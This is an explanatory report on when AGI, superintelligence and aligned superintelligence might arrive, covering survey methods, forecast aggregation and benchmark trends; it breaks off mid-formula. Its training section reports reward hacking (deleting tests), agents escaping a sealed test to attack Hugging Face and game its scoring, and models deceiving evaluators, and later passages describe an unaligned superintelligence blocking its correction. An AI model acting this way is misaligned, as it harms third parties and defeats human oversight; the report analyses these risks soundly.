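# When AGI and superintelligence might arrive, and why aligned superintelligence could take far longer

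## What AGI, superintelligence and aligned superintelligence mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work human experts can do. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all of that work. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend, even where they cannot check. *The Problem* (2024), a position paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says the leading AI companies openly aim to build AI general enough to do anything a human can do. MIRI wants governments to step in before anyone builds superintelligence.

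Researchers, forecasters and company heads all predict when these events will happen, and they may happen at different times. A company might be able to build a superintelligence years before anyone knows how to build an aligned one. That gap is hard to estimate, partly because forecasters use very different tests for what counts as "AGI".

### The tests behind the word "AGI"

The AI Impacts surveys, which have polled AI researchers since 2016, avoid the term AGI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Adoption could take much longer. Astral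 Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives only even odds that AI will actually be doing half of knowledge-work jobs less than ten years after it becomes able to do 90% of them.

The same survey also asked about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The dates for this and for HLMI were about 70 years apart, although they should be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that they were still 56 years apart in the newest round. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The gap may exist because only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, or because respondents had to think about truck drivers and surgeons before they answered about all occupations. Some may have pictured physical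 work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". A date from these surveys is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which question was asked.

Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of volunteer forecasters, prefers concrete exercises. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, a question that the site later renamed to ask about "weakly general" AI, sets four of them, all of which a typical college-educated person could do. One system must:

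- pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which, at the standard of a contest called the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on Winograd problems, where common sense settles what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, having seen fewer than ten such exams in training;
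- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore its 24 rooms on less than 100 hours of play.

The LessWrong post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of these because it is the only one in which people try to expose the machine.

The site's harder question is about the "first general" AI system, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* reproduces its criteria on a prediction market. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio. It must also average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. Finally, it must be able to direct a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car.

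The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI in economic terms, as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, sets a higher bar in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model of AI progress. The model's milestone of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) requires a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

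The last column of the table gives the results for a hypothetical system that does every desk job better than 90% of professionals, for half their pay, but cannot control a robot.

| Test | What the system must do | Human standard | The desk-only system |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task, better and more cheaply | Human workers | Fails: it cannot wire a house |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Human workers | Fails: it cannot operate on a patient |
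| Metaculus, "weakly general" | Turing test, pronoun problems, school mathematics, one video game | A typical college-educated person | Probably passes |
| Metaculus, "first general" | Long Turing test, exam questions, programming, model car | At least some humans | Fails: no model car |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, within a cost limit | 90th-percentile professional | Passes |
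| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top experts | Fails unless it also matches the very best |

Such a system would upend most office work, yet it would fail four of the six tests for AGI. It would also fail the Forecasting Research Institute's test if it cost ten times a professional's pay to run, even if its abilities were the same, and the "weakly general" test if its developers had trained it on old SAT papers. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that Metaculus' harder test includes robotics but not long projects or new scientific ideas, so a model could pass it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

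This is why people can look at the same systems in late 2026 and disagree about whether AGI already exists. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the company's newest model, Astra, may begin the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October poll of 103 researchers in which about a fifth agreed that AGI is here. The poll's definition required only that AI match a well-trained human across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

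Forecasts often use two narrower milestones because they concern the work of building AI itself. An Automated Coder (AC) can do all the coding in an AI company. The AI Futures Project describes this in plain terms as the point where the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. From that point, AI systems could design and train their own successors with little human help, which is known as recursive self-improvement.

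### Three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard account of superintelligence in his 2014 book of that name, where he distinguished three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, sets them out:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects which together far outperform any one of them, above all on work that splits into parts.
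- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, in the way that humans do things no other animal can.

Bostrom thought any form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so they all have the same "indirect reach" even though they start out good at different things.

AGI in software may count as two of these forms almost from the day it exists. Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that a company trains a model exactly as good as its best engineer and ten times as fast, and has enough chips to run 100,000 copies. Each copy would do a year's work in about five weeks, and together they would do a million engineer-years of work per calendar year. No human organisation comes near that amount of skilled work, even though each copy could only have ideas that the engineer could have had. A company could not expand its human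 workforce this way, because training another engineer takes decades, while copying the model takes minutes.

The part of this argument about speed seems stronger than the part about adding more minds. *Superintelligence 5* notes that ten people looking for one fact on the internet find it only a little sooner than one person would, while someone who ran at ten times the speed would find it ten times sooner. One reader commented below the summary that significant discoveries per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by as much, so the extra scientists had added almost nothing. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. The commenter had not put his data online, and the dispute was not resolved. Still, a million engineer-years of work clearly need not produce a million times as much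 progress as one.

Running many copies of an AGI at high speed blurs the line between AGI and superintelligence, so forecasters who need a date for superintelligence usually define it by quality. In the AI Futures Project's model, superintelligence arrives when the gap between the AI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. This standard is demanding, but MIRI argues that machines will not stall at the human level. One reason it gives is that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Another is the board game Go, where AI went within about a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which most intellectual work lacks, so it is better evidence that AI can surpass human ability than that it would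 do so as quickly in other fields.

### Training, alignment and reward hacking

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, the model receives a passage of text with the next word missing and outputs a guess. An algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the right word more likely. After many repetitions, the model predicts text very well and has learned facts, languages and a good deal of reasoning. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score from people, another model, or a program that checks whether the code runs or the sum is right. The algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high score.

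Developers choose what to score, and the training algorithm finds parameters that score well, but nobody writes the model's aims into it. Nobody can yet tell from its billions of parameters what the resulting system is, in effect, trying to do. Alignment requires the system to pursue what its developers or users meant, and any score is only a proxy for that.

Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing what its designers intended. A model that has to make a failing program pass its tests may repair the program, or it may delete the tests. If the scoring program only counts failures, both earn full marks, and training reinforces both equally. A much larger incident in July 2026 was somewhat similar. During a test meant to measure hacking skill inside a sealed environment, agents built by OpenAI (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) got out and attacked the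 AI company Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that outside investigators found some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and outwit it. The incident is also an early, if crude, case of many AI agents working as a collective.

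Developers can correct a model when they catch it doing something like this. It is harder to tell whether a model that behaves well under inspection does what people intend or just whatever scores well when someone is looking. Tests can't distinguish the two, because they behave differently only where nobody checks: in work too long to read or too difficult for the reader to judge, or in situations where the model can detect that it is not in a test. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, mentions reports that models have already tried to deceive their evaluators in simulations. The Bloomberg article adds a related worry that Astra, which OpenAI describes as safer than its predecessors, may also be less transparent, making it harder for people to see how it reaches its answers.

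Alignment in this sense is also narrower than safety, because a perfectly aligned superintelligence would carry out its owner's intentions, good or bad. TVW quotes Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, as calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, and alignment as defined here does nothing to prevent that.

### How to read a forecast

In this field, a "timeline" is a forecast of when something will happen. A careful one is a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible year. The median is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening, not the year in which they expect it. Someone with a median of 2032 thinks a later date is as likely as an earlier one.

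These distributions are nearly always lopsided, because an event that has not happened yet cannot happen before today but can happen arbitrarily late. In an old copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, forecasters gave a 25% chance by mid-2027, 50% by late 2031 and 75% by spring 2042, with 2.3% for dates after 2199. Going from 25% to 50% takes four and a half years, and going from 50% to 75% takes more than ten. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had an even longer right tail for the Automated Coder, with 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. He has since moved his forecasts much earlier. A tail that long mostly reflects the forecaster's doubts about their own reasoning. Astral Codex Ten explains its probability for dates after 2045 as "residual uncertainty that maybe I'm fundamentally wrong about everything".

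The median of a group forecast may not match any respondent's own median. Grace and colleagues collected three points from each respondent, such as the years by which they would give HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, fitted a smooth curve through the points, and averaged the curves. If one person gives a 90% chance by 2035 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%, so the group's median is 2035, which is neither person's own median.

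Conditions change the meaning of a date most of all. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, in spring 2026, gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Only on the assumption that this happens did they give a median of 2050, with 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying through, the unconditional chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and by 2065 about 60%. The year with a plain 50% chance therefore lies somewhere between the two, later than the headline figure. (The sum is rough, because it multiplies the medians of two separate sets of answers.)

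Lifland and colleagues attach a different condition to their 2026 forecasts, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke of slowing down in September 2026, and anyone who expects them to follow through has reason to expect later dates.

### Three dates and the alignment lag

With the terms fixed, the dates are:

- the AGI date, when AI first passes whichever test of AGI the forecaster has named;
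- the superintelligence date, when someone could first build a superintelligence of any kind;
- the aligned date, when someone could first build a superintelligence that reliably does what people intend.

The alignment lag is the aligned date minus the superintelligence date. It cannot be negative, since anyone who can build an aligned superintelligence can build a superintelligence. It could be zero if the methods are ready in time. A forecaster cannot find the median lag by subtracting one median date from the other, because the two dates depend on each other. If superintelligence comes early, alignment research will have had less time.

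The dates for AGI, superintelligence and aligned superintelligence all depend on what people do. Commercial rivalry pushes AI companies to build more capable systems whether or not anyone plans for the result, but how soon alignment methods arrive depends on how many researchers work on them, how much computing power companies give those researchers, and whether there is still time to use what they find. A deliberate slowdown would delay superintelligence while alignment research continued, which would shorten the lag between superintelligence and aligned superintelligence.

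Aligned superintelligence may also never arrive. If someone builds an unaligned superintelligence first, it will pursue something other than what its makers wanted, and their attempts to correct or replace it will interfere with that pursuit. A system far better than humans at planning, persuasion and computer security might well be able to stop them, and then nobody could build an aligned one. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, while LeCun thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. Lifland and colleagues believe the trouble could start before superintelligence, because a company might use a misaligned SAR to build its successors, and they think no company is on track to align a SAR.

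A forecast of when aligned superintelligence will arrive therefore needs a separate probability for "never", which the long right tail of an ordinary forecast does not include. That probability depends partly on how difficult alignment is and partly on whether the builders would wait until it is solved, so forecasters need to state their assumptions about both.

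## What surveys and forecasting panels say about the date of AGI

Surveys published in 2026 variously estimated a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, 2042, 2050 and 2098. Researchers disagree about AI, but much of this spread comes from how the organisers worded the question, how they combined thousands of answers into one date, and who chose to reply.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has asked published AI researchers its HLMI question four times. In 2016 it wrote to 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. Their combined forecast in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061. About 700 researchers answered in 2022, and the 50% date moved only slightly, to 2059. Fourteen months later, AI Impacts widened the pool to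 six conferences and journals and received 2,778 responses. The 50% date fell to 2047. The questions were nearly identical to earlier ones, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so new wording does not explain the drop, although the wider pool might explain some of it.

The newest answers date from December 2024, but AI Impacts published them only in September 2026. Portfolio reports that invitations went to 19,874 addresses and about one person in ten replied. The analysis covered 1,580 responses, after excluding people invited by mistake, and put the 50% date for HLMI at 2042. That date was 18 years away, compared with 45 years for the researchers surveyed in 2016. The 2024 respondents had not seen any model from 2025 or 2026.

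Nearly all of this change came after 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019 that gave a 50% date of 2060. The survey also re-questioned a small group of people who had answered in 2016. Their combined date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though a shift of that size could be chance. Researchers' expectations seem to have changed little for six years and then moved sharply earlier around the time ChatGPT appeared.

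### Panels, prediction sites and smaller polls

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts (AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists) and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting political and economic events. In the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave a slightly earlier year for it, 2047 instead of the experts' 2050. Their unconditional chance of AGI by 2047 is about 40%, by the same rough multiplication used earlier for the experts.

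The question is about the panel's future opinion because the institute needs some way to settle the forecast, and no official body will announce AGI. The answers therefore depend on both what AI will be able to do and how soon a majority of the panel will acknowledge it. If the members are hard to convince, the date could fall years after a system has passed the test. Answers in this form are also easy to misreport. In an earlier report, the institute presented 23% as the probability that a "rapid" scenario would come closest to the truth by 2030. The figure was actually the experts' average estimate of the share of panellists who would say that it had. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out.

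Metaculus' volunteers expect AGI much sooner. 80,000 Hours found that in February 2026 they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033 on the site's harder question, which includes building a model car. In 2020, their median was 50 years away. In the year before February 2026, however, both the 25% and the 50% dates moved later by two years.

In the same month, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the study of threats to humanity's survival, answered a survey and agreed to share their responses. They estimated when AI would be able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone adopted it. Their median answer was also 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and none was later than 2045. Several respondents said they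 gave later dates because the definition included manual jobs, which in one case added one to three years.

Setting the threshold for AGI at 90% of paid human tasks gives a much earlier date than requiring AI to do every occupation. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years and 99% of them within 50 years.

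The most recent poll, which the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026, also used the loosest definition of AGI. Playtech reports that about a fifth of respondents thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five. About two thirds therefore believed AGI had arrived or expected it by 2031. Yet 52% of the same respondents said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% think both that a breakthrough is necessary and that it has happened or will happen within five years.

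| Who answered | When | How many | What had to happen | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | 2016 | 352 | HLMI | 2061 |
| Published AI researchers | 2022 | About 700 | HLMI | 2059 |
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | 2,778 | HLMI | 2047 |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | 1,580 | HLMI | 2042 |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Same survey | Machines could do every occupation | 2098 |
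| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | AI could fill over 90% of roles | 2033 |
| Metaculus forecasters | February 2026 | Nearly 2,000 | Long Turing test, exams, programming, model car | 2033 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | At least 264, with superforecasters | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | As above | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |

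### What the gap between tasks and occupations implies

The dates for HLMI and full automation of labour lie a human lifetime apart because of how the question was worded. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that AI Impacts asked some participants about tasks (HLMI) and others about occupations (full automation of labour), so no respondent flatly contradicted themselves. Both groups came from the same pool of researchers, so one group can hardly have known much more about AI than the other.

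In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi wondered what the respondents could have been picturing for the decades between the two dates. The dates imply that machines will do everything better and more cheaply than people, including AI research, and that two generations will then pass before machines can do every job. He guessed that respondents had chosen not to think about it too hard. 80,000 Hours suggests, more charitably, that they imagined a few jobs, such as the priesthood, would stay human whatever machines could do. That could explain some of the gap, but the question was about whether anyone could build such machines, not whether anyone would want to use them.

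A second inconsistency is harder to explain away. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave AI only a 10% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2043. The median for doing every task better than people by the same year was 30%, according to the raw answers tabulated in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). AI research is one of those tasks, so HLMI cannot be the more likely of the two. Perhaps people who read "every task" imagine a very capable general AI without considering each thing it would have to do, whereas a named occupation makes them think of the difficulties. If so, 2042 may be closer to the date when researchers expect an impressive AI than to the date when they expect machines to outdo people at everything.

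The answers also depend on whether the question fixes the year or the probability. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the year by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance, and the other half for the probability by a given year. In 2023 the median respondent asked for a year gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent asked for a probability gave it only 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. Adamczewski notes that fixing the year produces later forecasts throughout the survey. This may be because unsure people tend to type small numbers, which mean an early date when the answer is in years but a late one when it is a percentage.

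AI Impacts has defended its surveys in an *FAQ*, which attributes some people's low opinion of the method to misunderstandings and acknowledges that the write-up of the 2022 round was terse. Careful sampling does address the worry that the organisers simply asked their friends, but even a perfectly representative sample of researchers would still give two very different dates in response to two very similar questions.

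The expected date for automating all occupations has also been unstable over time. AI Impacts reports that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected dates for human-level performance moved one to five decades earlier, depending on the question. The HLMI date moved by little more than one decade, so the five-decade shift was in the date for full automation of labour. A shift that large in fourteen months suggests that the forecast had little basis.

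### How thousands of answers become one date

The curve that AI Impacts' analysts have fitted to each respondent's three points is a gamma distribution, a lopsided hump that starts at zero and has a long right tail. Two adjustable numbers determine its shape and its width. The analysts choose the two numbers that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities the person gave and those on the curve. Then they average all the curves, year by year:

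F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability of arrival by year *t* on person *i*'s curve, and *n* is the number of people. The published 50% date is the year when F(t) reaches one half.

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers to see how much each step matters. The fitting step is crude because a curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points, and it tends to miss one of the outer points badly. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The combined forecast still barely changed when he used more flexible curves that pass through all three points.

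How the answers are averaged matters far more. Suppose five researchers give HLMI by 2040 a chance of 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90% (invented numbers). The mean is about 32% and the median is 5%. The two high answers raise the mean, but the median would still be 5% if both had been 6%. For early years, the real answers often include many low probabilities and a few high ones, so the median is below the mean. For later years, most answers are close to 100%, and a few low ones pull the mean below the median. A median curve therefore rises later and more steeply, which makes the forecast look more certain.

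Averaging the years instead of the probabilities works badly because respondents can enter arbitrarily large numbers. Among respondents asked how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a 50% probability, the median answer was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. For a 90% probability, the mean was about 457,000 years. The median avoids this problem, and it gives the same result whether taken over years or over probabilities.

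Some statisticians prefer a third method, the geometric mean of odds, because it gives extreme opinions more weight. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%. If the first person becomes ten times more doubtful and says 0.1%, the ordinary mean only falls to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. But this method doesn't work on the raw survey answers, because many of the fitted curves are practically at 0 or 1 in any given year, and a single such value pulls the whole result to 0 or 1. Adamczewski could use it only after capping the extreme answers. He found that the ordinary mean gives roughly the same result as the geometric mean of odds when every probability below 10% is treated as 10% and every one above 90% as 90%. That cap seemed severe to him, since the survey itself asks about the 10% and 90% points.

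He also combined the answers about tasks and occupations, which AI Impacts had reported separately, into a single forecast. The table compares his forecast with the results from the older method.

| What counts as arrival | How the curves are combined | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI) | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
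| Tasks and occupations together | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's choices move the headline date from 2047 to 2073 using the same survey answers, but they are not clearly better. He has very low confidence that the median improves on the mean, and only moderate confidence in merging the two questions. He is much surer that a summary should show how far the experts disagree. A quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. He also found that the date for tasks has been reported much more widely than the later date for occupations, though the two have equal standing. Instead of a single figure, he recommends a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

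### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

People who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it, worry about it or bet on it, so some surveys include more of them than others do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could measure this effect because they had polled attendees at three conferences. Every forecast differed significantly by conference, and people at a meeting devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than the rest.

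The safety leaders polled in February 2026 are an extreme case, because few people would make a career of preventing an AI catastrophe if they expected AGI in 2090. One attendee complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas, and had promoted essays by prominent members of that circle before the poll. The organisers replied that attendees' votes decided which essays were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. Either way, the poll is weak evidence of when AGI will come, though it is good evidence of what this community believes.

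A group selected in this way may still be right. Its members may have joined the field because they already believed in early AGI, or come to believe in it by studying the evidence closely, and a survey cannot distinguish the two. The same problem arises when comparing two groups of skilled forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month tournament, described by Hadshar and the institute, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated their predictions in several stages. According to 80,000 Hours, the 33 superforecasters who answered a question about AGI gave a median 25% chance by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record and a much stronger interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030 on the same definition. The release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts explains some of the difference, but the rest could reflect either Samotsvety's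 knowledge of AI or its enthusiasm for it.

AI Impacts' sample is broader but has the opposite bias. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts believes that the sample under-represents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences from which it draws names. The people who see the newest systems first are therefore the least likely to be asked. Those who are asked are experts in some branch of AI, which does not make them good at judging trends across the whole field.

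In early 2025, the heads of AI companies were predicting AGI in two to five years. They see the newest systems before anyone else, but they also have the strongest reason to exaggerate, since talk of imminent AGI helps them raise money.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can fully score a forecast of AGI before AGI arrives, but the same kinds of people have made many shorter-term forecasts that can be checked sooner. The oldest of these come from the 2016 AI Impacts survey. Seven years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the survey's 32 milestones and judged the experts' dates, on the whole, "just right". Language models then surprised the field. 80,000 Hours notes that researchers in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

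Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, did the most careful scoring of forecasts, using predictions for 2025 from 421 people who had answered a survey by the AI Digest, a newsletter and website about AI. Most respondents were junior, and half expected HLMI by 2030, so probably few groups were more inclined to expect rapid progress. Their predictions included the best scores at the end of 2025 on several benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

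| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (RE-Bench; 1 = human experts' score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Hacking competition tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
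| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters came close on three or four of the five benchmarks and were about 20 points too low on the hacking tasks. Their biggest error was underestimating revenue. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Many of them assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold in a year, which would have brought it to $19 billion at most, even from a more accurate start of $6.4 billion. It actually grew almost fivefold. Of the social effects, they overestimated only the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's biggest problem.

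More cautious groups have since forecast less accurately. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task, measured by how long it would take a skilled human, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, a new measurement put the record at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the progress the panel had expected to take about eight months had already happened.

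Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the eighteen months up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were the only group that had mostly been too optimistic. He found that events they expected within six months took six to eighteen months. Multiplying the time to AGI they predicted in early 2025 by the same factor of one to three would put AGI between 2027 and 2040, though a correction that works for six-month predictions may not work for longer ones.

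Todd expected faster AI progress than most of the panel, but he still underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, a level he had not expected until about 2030. One of his mistakes was to measure progress in percentage points. On a benchmark where progress follows an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just doubled a very low score may be much closer to a high score than it seems.

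The largest error Todd found is in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024. The median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of them. Mathematicians may need years to confirm the solution, but by October AI had solved hundreds of less famous open problems.

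Todd selected these questions himself, and some of the most striking misses concern mathematics and coding contests, where AI has improved fastest. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published an analysis of older Metaculus forecasts that also found underestimates of AI progress on benchmarks, though nobody else had thoroughly checked its results.

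Forecasters also tend to be overconfident, in both directions. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked visitors to his website for ranges that would contain the right answer 90% of the time. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no more than half could contain any one answer, even though people were free to enter "0 to 100". If forecasters are this overconfident about 2027, readers should probably widen forecasters' ranges for AGI as well.

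### Whether benchmark errors carry over to the AGI date

Many people did not base their AGI dates on benchmarks, so benchmark results alone don't show that AGI will arrive earlier than the surveys suggest. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects AGI relatively soon, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who thinks it will take decades. Much of their disagreement is about how close a high benchmark score brings AI to doing a real job, rather than how quickly scores will rise. Among the 421 forecasters, those who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it sooner, and perhaps very slightly better, so a year of results did not show which group was right about HLMI.

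Experts on the institute's panel expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, but their median date for AGI, if it comes this century, is 2050. In effect, they allow four years for the benchmark and another twenty for everything it leaves out. If the benchmark takes half as long as they think and the other twenty years are unaffected, AGI moves only from 2050 to 2048. If everything goes twice as fast, AGI arrives in 2038. The AGI date depends mostly on those twenty years, while the experts' error so far concerns only the benchmark.

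There is some evidence about those twenty years too. Revenue is a rough measure of whether AI is useful outside tests, and even very bullish forecasters underestimated it by half. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of a breakthrough in mathematics by the end of 2027, partly because he thought solving problems with known answers might be very different from having new ideas, but the gap turned out to be small. Both cases suggest that at least some of the obstacles people expected beyond the benchmarks are smaller than they seemed. But proofs are much easier to check than most professional work. AI has also had no large effect on employment, which could be because it still can't do much of that work or because adoption is slow.

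The trend in the surveys is another reason to expect AGI somewhat before 2042, the researchers' date. That date has moved earlier in every round since 2016, and a forecaster who can tell that next year's estimate will be earlier should already move this year's. The researchers also gave their estimate in December 2024, before the progress that surprised almost everyone. But the same reasoning would have misled anyone watching Metaculus in early 2025, because its dates soon moved two years further away.

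## Forecasts built on measured trends in AI progress

A forecaster can measure how fast AI has been improving and extend the trend, instead of asking people when AGI will arrive. The forecaster still has to judge what to measure, how long the trend will hold, and what level would amount to AGI. The best-known measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip notes that METR's chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report.

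### How METR measures a time horizon

Ordinary benchmarks are poor measures of long-term AI progress because models soon get almost everything right, and researchers then bring in harder tests whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. METR got around this by putting very different tasks on one scale, the time each takes a skilled human, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains.

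For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise on three sets of tasks. The shortest tasks were 66 fragments of a software developer's work that take one to 30 seconds. The longest included machine-learning research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. AI models then attempted the same tasks, and the time a task took people predicted well whether the models would succeed. METR's post of the same name (2025) suggests that this is because AI agents usually have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

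METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. This is an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success on a task of any length. One way to write it is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

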